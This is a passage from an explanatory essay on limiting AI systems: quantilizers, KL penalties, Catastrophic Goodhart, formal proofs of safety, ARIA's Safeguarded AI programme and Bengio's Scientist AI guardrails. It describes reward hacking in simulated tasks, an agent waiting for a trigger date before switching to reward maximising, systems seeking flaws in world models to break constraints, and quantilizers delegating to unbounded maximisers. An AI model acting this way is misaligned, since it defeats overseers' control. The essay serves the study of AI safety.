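| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | about 10% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | about 63% |
| 0.000001 | 100% | 100% |

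These figures are upper bounds. The true risk could be far lower, because many catastrophes would score too low to be selected. But the catastrophes people worry about most score well. If they all fall within the top 1 per cent, the risk from a quantilizer with q at 0.01 equals the upper bound.

As the last row shows, a system needs q at about one in a million to match the superhuman results that only one human attempt in a million would achieve, and at that level the guarantee offers no protection. Quantilizing is useful when catastrophes are much rarer than the success somebody wants. It could safely give a company the work of an unusually good engineer, but it is a poor way to get a discovery that no person has come near. It will never choose an action that has zero probability under the base distribution.

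### Is the base distribution safe?

The guarantee is relative to the base distribution, and "one in a million" was only an assumption. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher, testers would have to sample about three million actions without a catastrophe, and they would have to be able to recognise one.

It is also unclear where a safe distribution would come from. A developer could train a model on human behaviour and ask it what a good person would do, but the model might imitate someone who merely thinks he is good. A uniform distribution, which treats all options as equally likely, doesn't look safe because it discards the ordinary human habits that were supposed to make the base safe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with a uniform base in its formal results.

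The proof also treats every unforeseen effect as a harm. Carey dropped that assumption and divided what the designer wants into a part the score captures and a part it leaves out. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the part left out can make an action much worse than its score but only slightly better. If that part can make actions enormously better or worse, only pure imitation has any guarantee. Ordinary human actions might have huge good and bad side effects that roughly cancel out, and a quantilizer could keep the bad ones and lose the good.

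Carey then tried the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty scores, using recordings of people playing. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the higher-scoring recordings.

In all three tasks, a system trained simply to maximise the score gamed it. One kept a car on the right-hand hill instead of driving it to the finish line, another leaned a walking robot forward until it fell over, and the third trapped a pinball between two bumpers. The quantilizers beat these maximisers at what the designer actually wanted. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the robot task, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore somewhat overstated.

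### Many small decisions, and one big one

The 10 per cent figure for 1,000 decisions depends on each decision carrying a separate risk. The figure does not hold if harm comes from a combination of actions that are harmless individually, as when someone commits fraud through a thousand ordinary-looking payments.

Taylor illustrates a gap in the guarantee with a far-fetched example. A program buys or sells one share every minute, with a coin toss as its base distribution, so no single choice can become more than twice as likely as it was. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes runs the record as software. The program could then write a dangerous AI one bit at a time.

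Quantilizing whole plans instead of single steps fixes this. Over 1,000 decisions the base risk is about 0.1 per cent, so with q at 0.01 the upper limit on the risk is again 10 per cent, and it now also covers combinations of steps. But the system loses most of its power, because it now performs like the best of a hundred human attempts at the whole job, which is much weaker than making a one-in-a-hundred choice at every step.

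A quantilizer can also undo its limit with a single action, by building or hiring an unlimited maximiser. MIRI answered that a quantilizer will avoid this as long as such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. This was reasonable to expect in 2015, but people now hand work to AI agents every day, so a faithful model of ordinary human behaviour would include telling an agent to get the best result it can. Designers could delete such actions from the base distribution, but they would have to recognise all of them, and Omohundro's doubts about blocking every route to self-improvement apply here too.

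### From a hard cap to a penalty

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but a closely related method is used to train language models. A developer first trains a base model to predict human text, then trains it further to produce answers that score highly with a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people like. To keep the language model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, developers commonly subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model departs from the base model.

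The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each thing the new model might do, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the new model makes it than the base model did, then average over what the new model actually does:

KL(P‖D) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/D(a)).

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is the base distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential function of its reward, then rescaled so that the total is 1. A high enough reward can therefore raise an answer's probability by any factor, whereas a quantilizer can raise it by a factor of at most 1/q.

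The difference matters a lot for rare disasters. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 can have a KL divergence of up to 4.6 nats from its base, but it never makes any action more than 100 times more likely. A model that raises the probability of one action from one in a million to one in a hundred, and otherwise behaves as before, makes that action 10,000 times more likely, yet its KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats. The KL penalty measures an average, so a large increase in the probability of an action that remains rare adds little to it.

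### When the reward has extreme errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved how bad this can get in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They treat the reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. The result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

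If the error makes the reward heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average reward with almost no penalty. It gives a total probability of c/t to answers with a very high reward t, and otherwise behaves like the base model. These answers add about c to the average reward, and c can be arbitrarily large. The penalty is roughly c/t times the logarithm of how rare the answers were under the base model. With heavy tails, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the penalty approaches zero as t increases. If true value is light-tailed, the model ends up no more useful than the base model, despite its higher reward.

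If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the penalty can make the true value arbitrarily high.

Kwa and colleagues proved similar results for a system that accepts only answers above a reward threshold, which is much like quantilizing. If the error in the reward is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back down to the base level. A quantilizer with a tiny q would then lose its safety guarantee without any gain in average true value.

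They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. Rewards for 16,000 answers from the chat model Llama 7B looked roughly normally distributed, though a test of one reward model on random text was ambiguous. An automated search for text with an extreme reward found nothing worth exploiting. A model that produced the highest-reward text from the search 1 per cent of the time would incur a penalty of about 13 nats and raise its average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so more exploitable text could exist.

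Light tails aren't enough on their own, because real errors probably depend on the quality of the answer. Suppose a reward model scores excellent and terrible answers perfectly but makes large random errors on middling ones. The highest scores will then go mostly to middling answers that the model happens to overrate, and selecting more strongly for high scores will make the system mediocre. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence of this general kind explains why earlier experimenters saw quality fall under heavy optimisation. They concluded that the KL penalty can't fully explain why this kind of training works.

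### When the base is only an imitation

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) criticises the other half of the arrangement, the model that the system is kept close to. Developers would like to keep the system close to people they trust, but they only have a model that predicts those people. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor can't rule out much of what those people might do, and it should be especially slow to rule out simple behaviour.

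Their theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor, which weighs every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives shorter programs more weight. Any hypothesis that fits the data can be given an extra clause, so that people behave exactly as before until the start of 2030 and from then on do whatever maximises the reward. Both versions fit the evidence so far equally well, and the second is only slightly longer, so the predictor has to keep giving it some weight. An agent can therefore wait until 2030 and then switch to maximising. The switch adds a one-off amount to its KL divergence from the predictor, and that amount depends mainly on the length of the added clause, however safe the real people are and however long the agent goes on. More data helps extremely slowly, because there is nearly always some simple event that hasn't happened yet and could trigger the switch.

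No real system is an ideal predictor, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation and got a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral played the student and served as the base model. The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half marks. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it early on by saying nothing, after which both sides stayed silent and used almost no more of it. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only some of the time. Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, judged the untrained base model the better teacher in 89 per cent of comparisons with the 20-nat agents and 85 per cent with the 10-nat ones.

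A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a chance of about 1 in 22,000 under the base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the agent had probably strayed further from real people than from the base model's imitation of them. The effect was no weaker in longer conversations, which suggests that developers should monitor the total divergence rather than the average per word. However, this was a handful of training runs on one toy task, and a silent teacher is very different from a machine that seizes control of its own reward. Cohen and colleagues accept that their models were too weak to test the theorem directly.

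They propose a more pessimistic base model, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any hypothesis about the trusted people that is still reasonably plausible. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system stops and asks a person for help. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, which they can make very likely, a KL limit relative to this model is at least as strict as one relative to the people themselves. The system also asks for help less often over time.

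At the time, nobody knew how to compute such a model, or even a trustworthy approximation. Using one would also limit a system's performance, since a system that must avoid radically inhuman behaviour will miss some superhuman solutions. Cohen and colleagues accept that limitation and aim for performance that is "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman".

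## Proving that a system stays within its limits

The guarantee on a quantilizer depends on the safety of its base distribution, which nobody knows how to prove. Other researchers start from limits simple enough to write as mathematics, such as a maximum amount of memory, and try to prove that a system cannot exceed them. A proof covers every case, including those that testers would not think to try, provided that the mathematical description of the system is right.

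### Omohundro's scaffolding

Omohundro expected capable systems to look for ways around any ban on self-improvement, but he still saw a use for limits early on. *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro, 2013) compares his approach to building a stone arch, which ancient builders supported with a wooden form until it could stand on its own. Developers would first build heavily restricted systems and prove them safe, then use those systems to design less restricted successors and prove those safe too.

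*We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (Omohundro, 2013) proposes four limits for the first systems. They would run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably under specified conditions, and improve themselves only in ways that kept these limits in place. *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (Omohundro, 2015) adds a ban on systems copying themselves without permission. As a fallback, a system would shut itself down if any measurement of its surroundings fell outside a narrow range.

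Omohundro's scaffolding plan holds systems below superintelligence only until they have helped to build something stronger. He acknowledged that safety is harder to specify for advanced systems that engage with the world, and he left that problem for later. A proof that the first system stays within its memory limit does not help specify what a later system, such as one running a hospital, must never do. Omohundro wanted the early systems to help by modelling human values. If they got those values wrong, the error could enter the later specifications, and the proofs would not reveal it.

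### Proofs that come with the code

Ten years later, Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark extended the plan to the world's computing hardware in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They want AI systems to write programs together with proofs that the programs meet their specifications, an older idea called proof-carrying code. Powerful chips would run only programs that come with such a proof. No AI system would be allowed to write the program that checks the proofs.

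This arrangement relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. One checker for a standard system of mathematics is 300 lines long, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. But the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length. If a proof takes 40 yes-or-no choices, there are about a trillion candidates. If the problem can be split into two halves of 20 choices each, there are only about two million. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI would get good at finding such splits, as programmers do when they divide a large program into parts.

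Tegmark and Omohundro did not expect the finished programs to be neural networks, whose inner workings looked too messy to verify. They argued that a network's advantage is that it learns well, and that ordinary code could then do what the network had learned to do, perhaps just as fast. The difficult step is getting the knowledge out of the network. They worried that a system might need to be at the level of AGI before it could turn everything it knows into code, which might be too late. Alternatively, a second AI system could study the first one's network and extract the code.

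### Three parts, and a cart on a track

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a general framework with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

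Suppose an AI system drives a cart along a warehouse track, with a staircase just past the 100-metre mark. Once a second, the system commands a move of up to five metres in either direction.

The world model has two assumptions: the cart may slip but never ends up more than one metre further along than commanded, and it does not move with the brakes on. The specification is that the cart never passes the 100-metre mark.

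Engineers then put a small program between the AI system and the wheels. If the cart is at position x and the command is to move u metres, the program allows the move only if

x + u + 1 ≤ 100.

Suppose a program controls a cart that must not pass a mark. The program allows a move only if the cart, even with some slip, will be at or before the mark a second later. Otherwise it puts the brakes on. This rule guarantees that the cart never passes the mark, however long it runs, because the cart starts before the mark and each second it either makes a move that ends at or before the mark or stays where it is.

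The proof doesn't depend on the AI system's code. The system could be a network with a trillion weights that nobody understands, and a later model could replace it without any change to the proof. Few of the limits in earlier proposals hold up this well as systems improve. But the proof does depend on the world model, and the framework allows different degrees of assurance about that model. A weak version might use a trained simulator that nobody can read, while stronger versions use models audited by experts or derived from the laws of physics.

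### The argument that containment is impossible

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no such approach can work for a superintelligence. The argument rests on Alan Turing's proof, published in the 1930s, that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will finish or run for ever. If such a tester existed, somebody could write a program that runs the tester on its own code and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts. The tester would be wrong about that program, so it cannot exist. The tester's task is called the halting problem, and computer scientists describe it as undecidable.

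Alfonseca and colleagues then showed that a general test for harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation and, if T ever finishes, does something that harms people.
3. T cannot hurt anyone while it runs in isolation, so HaltHarm does harm if T halts and otherwise does none.
4. Run the harm test on HaltHarm. The result reveals whether T halts.
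5. This works for every T and I, so the harm test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

For example, T might search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. To decide whether this HaltHarm is dangerous, the test would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on since 1742.

Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program on any input and would have at least one harmful action available. They concluded that nobody can compute whether to let it act.

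Alfonseca and colleagues also cited Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. It states that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. Alfonseca and colleagues count displaying superintelligence as such a property, so people might not know when a superintelligent machine has arrived.

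They stated Rice's theorem too broadly, as a result about any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The theorem applies only to what a program computes, not to the length of its code or the time it takes. Anyone can check whether a program is longer than a page by looking at it, or whether it stops within a thousand steps on a given input by running it for a thousand steps.

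### Why the theorem does not rule out provable limits

Turing's result rules out a test that is right about every program, but the makers of a limited system need a proof about only one program, and they can write that program so that the proof is easy. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy argues that people can never fully control advanced AI, but he accepts that they can verify a fixed noughts-and-crosses program from its source code. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. A system held below that level is one of the easier cases he leaves for future work.

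An undecidable problem can still be solved in particular cases. A good illustration is the busy beaver, which Alfonseca and colleagues used to support the opposing view. A busy beaver is a program that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers, and in 2016 about 40 programs with five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024 volunteers in an online project, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

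A safety check can also be allowed to reject some harmless programs, as long as it stops every harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no control can both stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. Rejecting every program that can't be proved safe is much easier. A checker that did this would reject HaltHarm, because the code contains an instruction to harm people. It would also reject some harmless programs, and the owner would lose the use of them.

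Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They wrote that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would use unrestricted programming languages and take the state of the world as input. They thought machines would need this freedom to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. That may be a good reason to expect provable systems to be less useful, but it is a weak objection to building a restricted system, since the people who restrict it have already accepted that loss.

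Not everything inside the system has to be restricted. The cart's driver can run any program, and no one has to predict what it will do, because the small program checks each move before it happens. This only works because passing the 100-metre mark is easy to define. For a system that advises millions of people, engineers would need an equally clear rule for what counts as a harmful sentence.

### Finite machines and short proofs

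Real computers, unlike Turing machines, have limited memory. A computer with n bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ states. Without outside input, it must halt or repeat a state within 2ⁿ steps, and once it repeats a state it will loop forever. The halting problem for such a machine is therefore decidable. Input lets the machine take different paths through its states but doesn't add any, so a checker could in principle search them all for a bad one.

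Proving that a system stays within its limits by checking every possible state is hopeless in practice. A memory of 300 bits, less than 40 bytes, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property of a finite machine has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI system might find that way. The logic is right, and it implies that a safe finite machine has a proof of its safety, but that proof might be a list of 10⁹⁰ states. An engineer who fails to find a proof therefore can't tell whether the machine is unsafe or the proof is just too long to find.

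The cart has a short proof because its rule works the same way at every position. Large systems have to be designed with that kind of regularity. Programmers have written an operating system kernel, seL4, together with proofs of its properties, but doing so took what Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan effort".

### Which limits people can write down

Limits on the machine itself are the easiest for engineers to specify. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* adds a few simple limits on behaviour, including geofences (boundaries on where a system may go), time limits and kill switches.

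| Limit | A possible specification | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Stops after a fixed number of steps | Somebody can start it again |
| Memory | Never uses more than a fixed number of bytes | It may store data on another machine |
| Location | Stays inside a mapped boundary | The position sensor may be wrong |
| Shutdown | Stops within one second of a signal | Somebody has to send the signal |
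| Self-modification | Never writes to its own code or weights | It may help to build a different system |
| Intelligence | No agreed formula that anyone can compute | Nearly everything |
| Harm | No general definition | Nearly everything |

A limit on steps or memory is also easy to enforce, because a counter can stop the program when it reaches the maximum. But steps and memory don't reliably indicate how dangerous a system is. A system could be dangerously persuasive in very few steps, and a huge weather calculation could be harmless. Makers have to choose a measurable limit, prove that the system stays within it, and then argue separately that this limit keeps the system below a dangerous level.

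Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with problems where the gap is small. They write that it is fairly easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They put off harder requirements, such as "don't drive humanity extinct", until later.

### When the world model is wrong

If an oil spill made the cart slip by two metres instead of the one metre assumed in the proof, the cart could go down the stairs even though the proof was still valid.

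*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a simple bound for this kind of error. Suppose the chance that the world departs from the model is at most ε at each step. Then the chance that the model holds for n steps is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in 10,000 and the cart makes one move a second, the bound falls to about 37 per cent in under three hours. If ε is one in a billion, the bound is still about 97 per cent after a year. These figures are pessimistic because most slips happen far from the stairs, but they show how accurate a world model has to be for a proof about a long period to be useful. Nobody has a model of a city or an economy with an error close to one in a billion.

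An intelligent system could make the errors more frequent. Engineers would estimate ε from ordinary operation, but Omohundro warned in 2013 that a system with a reason to break its constraints would seek out situations where the model is wrong. He gave a real example from cryptography, in which one virtual machine recovered another's secret key by observing the behaviour of their shared hardware, although the formal model treated the two machines as separate. A commenter defending Tegmark and Omohundro in the LessWrong discussion *Provably Safe AI* counts only mathematical proof and the laws of physics as absolute guarantees, but someone still has to describe correctly how those laws apply to a specific chip and the room it is in.

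For this reason Omohundro wanted both a proof from outside and a system whose goals give it no reason to break the constraint. The proof therefore depends more on the system's motives than Tegmark and Omohundro later suggested when they wrote that people could check proofs whether or not the system that produced them was aligned. People can check the proof, but a hostile system could still look for flaws in its assumptions.

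### Neural networks and missing definitions

A self-driving car's vision network should recognise pedestrians, but no one can define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so there is no precise claim to prove. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that some components of AI systems have no formal specification. Engineers can sometimes specify the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, for example by requiring that it never hits anything, but they then need a world model that includes pedestrians and what they might do.

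Even a clearly stated property can be impractical to prove when the system includes a neural network. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann warns that an ordinary proof that a network controlling a power grid keeps the grid stable may be intractable to find. She favours certificates, mathematical objects that imply the property and are much easier to check than to find. For the cart, the certificate is simply the distance left to the 100-metre mark, which the safety program never lets fall below zero. For a power grid, engineers would train a second network to supply a similar quantity, then check that this quantity behaves as required in every state the model allows.

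If AI systems do most of this work, people will mainly have to check the specification and the assumptions. AI companies already use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, which makes it hard for people to know whether the oversight works. A small proof checker avoids part of that problem because a person can read all of it. A world model of a national grid would be far longer. Ammann says the programme still has to develop tools for reviewing such models.

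### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government, has put £59 million into these ideas. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) proposed combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs. Dalrymple became the first director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be used only behind a "gatekeeper", a verified layer that keeps a general system within its limits, as the small program does for the cart.

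The programme has since dropped its plan to pay a team to develop specialised AI systems for the work, cancelling the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so models would probably gain many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help. The programme moved the £18 million it had set aside for the team to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

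The faster progress that made proofs easier to produce also made gatekeepers harder to require. Ammann judged in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA adds on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that progress had disproved the hypothesis "that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper does little good if people can download a similar model and run it without one. The chips that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed, which would run only proved code, would prevent this, but only if every maker of powerful chips adopted them.

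ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A call for proposals that ran until 1 July 2026 offered money to teams that build and verify security-critical components and to teams that try to break them. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

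Its proofs will therefore mostly protect other systems from AI, whereas the original plan was to use them to keep an AI system within limits. This is a sensible use of the mathematics, because people know how to write specifications such as "no entry without a valid key". A verified firewall can keep a very capable system out of a power station's controls, but it doesn't restrict what the system can do elsewhere.

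## Scientist AI: superhuman understanding without goals

A proof about an AI system is only as reliable as the world model it uses, and nobody can write an accurate model of a city or an economy by hand. In February 2025, a group led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, proposed Scientist AI, a system that would learn such a model from data and report how uncertain it is (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). The design puts no limit on the system's intelligence. The system would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would have no preference about what happens.

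The design rests on an account of agency close to Aguirre's scheme of autonomy, generality and intelligence. An agent needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to it). Bengio and colleagues claim that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. A person with locked-in syndrome, for instance, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another when the evidence doesn't require it. A program that sorts photographs on the evidence alone has no goal in this sense, but one that gives cats twice the weight of dogs does. Scientist AI would have no goals and only one kind of action, which is to output a probability.

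### From data to probabilities

The first component, the world model, proposes theories that explain the data in terms of causes and effects. It gives each theory T a weight that depends on how short the theory is and how well it fits:

weight of T ∝ 2^(−length of T in bits) × P(data | T).

Suppose an AI agent that looks after a company's servers proposes to delete a folder of old files. One theory is that nothing uses the folder, and another is that a billing program reads it once a month. The billing theory takes four more bits to write down, so it starts with a sixteenth of the other theory's weight. But the server logs show some activity at the start of each month, which is four times as probable under the billing theory. The final weights are therefore 80 per cent for the theory that the folder is unused and 20 per cent for the billing theory.

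The second component, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is right. In principle it averages the predictions of all the theories according to their weights. If deleting the folder does serious harm with probability 0.1 per cent under the first theory and 90 per cent under the second, the answer is

0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 0.18.

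A system that relied only on the leading theory would have estimated the risk at 0.1 per cent instead of 18 per cent. Ordinary training often produces this kind of overconfidence, because a network can score equally well by relying on just one of several explanations that fit the data.

Nobody can list every theory, so neural networks would approximate both the world model and the inference machine. Bengio and colleagues favour generative flow networks, which learn to produce candidates with probability proportional to their scores, instead of only the top-scoring one. The world model would also generate imaginary cases to train the inference machine. In the same way, a computer can generate as many practice games of Go as needed from rules that fit on a page. If good theories of the real world are similarly compact, the system should need far less real data than a language model.

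### Blocking a dangerous action

An operator can use Scientist AI as a guardrail by having it check each action that another AI system proposes. Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action violates at least one plausible meaning of a safety rule, and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold, such as 1 per cent. A second copy could check Scientist AI's own answers in the same way.

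Bengio, Cohen and others had already tested guardrails of this kind on a simulated bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards and dies if it makes a harmful choice. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) reports that a guardrail that averaged over theories prevented every death at low thresholds but allowed frequent deaths at higher ones. At a threshold of 10 per cent, many agents died even under a "cheating" guardrail that knew the true risks. As with a quantilizer, the risks add up over many actions, so an operator has to consider the number of actions when choosing the threshold.

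A more cautious guardrail uses the highest estimate from any theory that is still plausible, which in the server example is 90 per cent. If α is the cutoff for plausibility and p is the probability assigned to the true theory before any data came in, this guardrail overestimates the true risk at least 1 − α/p of the time. With α at 0.01 and p at 0.1, it does so at least 90 per cent of the time. In 10,000 simulated episodes, it overestimated the risk much more often than this minimum when α was large. But with a large α it usually underestimated the risk of actions that were harmful half the time, so its overall rate was good even though it failed on the actions that mattered most. A low α avoids this but blocks more harmless actions.

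No threshold removes this trade-off entirely. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guard on a language model can be right about every output only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. Such an algorithm is unlikely to exist for a policy like "causes no serious harm". Alfonseca and colleagues proved a similar result for programs.

### Keeping goals out

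An AI that only answers questions can still influence the world through the people who read its answers. If its training rewarded long-run accuracy, for example, it could earn more reward by giving answers that made the world more predictable. Scientist AI would therefore learn from a fixed set of data, and the effects of its answers would not influence its training.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this requirement consequence-invariance. Under it, developers may not even choose between two trained versions by checking which one's forecasts turned out better after release, though they can use those results as data in a later training run.

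The formal definition of consequence-invariance uses symmetry. If swapping two futures that the system's starting assumptions treat as equally likely changes how training treats the system, then training favours one of those futures. In one example from Bengio and colleagues, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and published forecasts influence which way it goes. A forecaster that respects the symmetry between up and down can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to pull just as hard towards −5. It could still steer the number towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged. They admit that consequence-invariance is difficult to certify from a system's behaviour, so an inspector would have to examine the training process.

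Scientist AI would also have no memory between questions, which would make it harder to pursue a plan over time. It would refuse questions with impossible premises. Any probability would be a consistent answer to such a question, so a hidden agent inside the network could choose whichever one served its purposes.

The simplicity rule is supposed to keep such agents out of the theories. Ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" make a theory 1,024 times less likely, and an elaborate scheme would need many more. This protection is weaker than it sounds, because a short extra clause is enough to make a hidden agenda wait for a future date, like the delayed switch that Cohen, Bengio and colleagues described in 2024. Bengio and colleagues add that plotting would use up computation that the network needs for accurate predictions, but they want more research on this threat.

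### Why more computation might make it safer

Bengio and colleagues claim that more computing power makes Scientist AI safer. With other safety limits, it usually weakens the limit, for example by letting the owner of a quantilizer search more actions. Scientist AI's training objective has a single best solution, which is the correct probability for each question given the data and the starting assumptions. More computation brings the network closer to that solution and leaves less room for answers that serve some other purpose. Because the world model can generate unlimited training cases, Bengio and colleagues expect progress to depend on computation rather than on the supply of real data.

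The claim assumes a lot. The probabilities converge to what the data support, which may not be the truth. If nothing in the data indicates that a new chemical is poisonous, unlimited computation won't reveal it. The language for writing theories must be able to express the true one, and the network has to find it. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter, where nobody can be sure of having found every peak without standing on every spot. They would start the system with all existing human theories so that it at least doesn't miss ideas people already have. As of 2025, the training methods had worked only on short theories in specific domains, with networks much smaller than the leading language models.

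Convergence also guarantees nothing about a network that is only partly trained, and every real network is. The main theorem of 2026 addresses this gap. Sort all possible predictors into bands by how far they are from the ideal solution. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share. Then

chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

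If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. With the same R and a C of 100 million, the limit would be 10 per cent. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a catastrophe would require the system to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions, which rarely happens by accident. They expect C to be small because training never rewards consequences. Both arguments are reasonable, but the researchers give no measured value for either number, and the theorem is reassuring only if R times C is small. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, hostile questions or interactions between several predictors.

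### The argument over tool AI

Much of this debate dates from 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* that the institute, which later became MIRI, had overlooked "tool AI". Google Maps is an example of such a tool: it works out a good route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought a far more capable system could work the same way, calculating which action would best serve some measure and explaining the result to a person instead of taking the action itself.

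Yudkowsky replied the same year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that a driver can easily judge a route, but a general planner would search through far more plans than people could check, using a measure that left out much of what people care about. It would also have to choose which of a plan's many consequences to mention. A person who followed its advice could do as much damage as an AI agent.

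Scientist AI avoids part of this problem because it estimates the risk of a given plan and doesn't search for the plan with the highest score. People would still want plans from it. Bengio and colleagues propose an additional network that generates experiments, favouring those likely to settle which theory is right. They concede that asking for action plans could bring back dangerous subgoals even without a reward. Yudkowsky's point about consequences still applies. If the operator asks only about specific harms, the system may never assess one that nobody thought of, and its answer to a general question about "serious harm" depends on how well it understands that phrase.

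Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, raised a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that a person who has to approve every step is slow and expensive, so the owner of a good tool will eventually let it act by itself. He also argued that agents learn better, because they can choose the data, experiments and computations they will learn most from.

Bengio and colleagues partly accept the point about learning. In their design, training would concentrate on cases where the network's approximations are poor, and people would run the experiments that the generator suggests. Nobody has shown that this would be enough for the system to keep up with agents that learn from their own actions. Bengio and colleagues use AlphaGo to illustrate how much a system can learn from generated games, but AlphaGo was trained to win, which makes it goal-directed by their own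 definition.

They largely agree with the economic argument. They write that competition between companies and countries already selects for more autonomous systems, and that only global coordination can stop it. They hope coordination will be easier if people can get many of the benefits without agents. The guardrail is a fallback in case people build agents anyway, but it is subject to the same competitive pressure, since a company whose agents it keeps blocking will be tempted to raise the threshold.

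### Forecasts, loops and human writing

Some forecasts change what they predict. Suppose a system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If it publishes 2 per cent, customers leave their money in the bank and the risk stays at 2 per cent. If it publishes 90 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money and the risk becomes 90 per cent. Both forecasts are accurate once published, so a system judged only on accuracy could pick either, and its choice would largely determine whether the bank fails.

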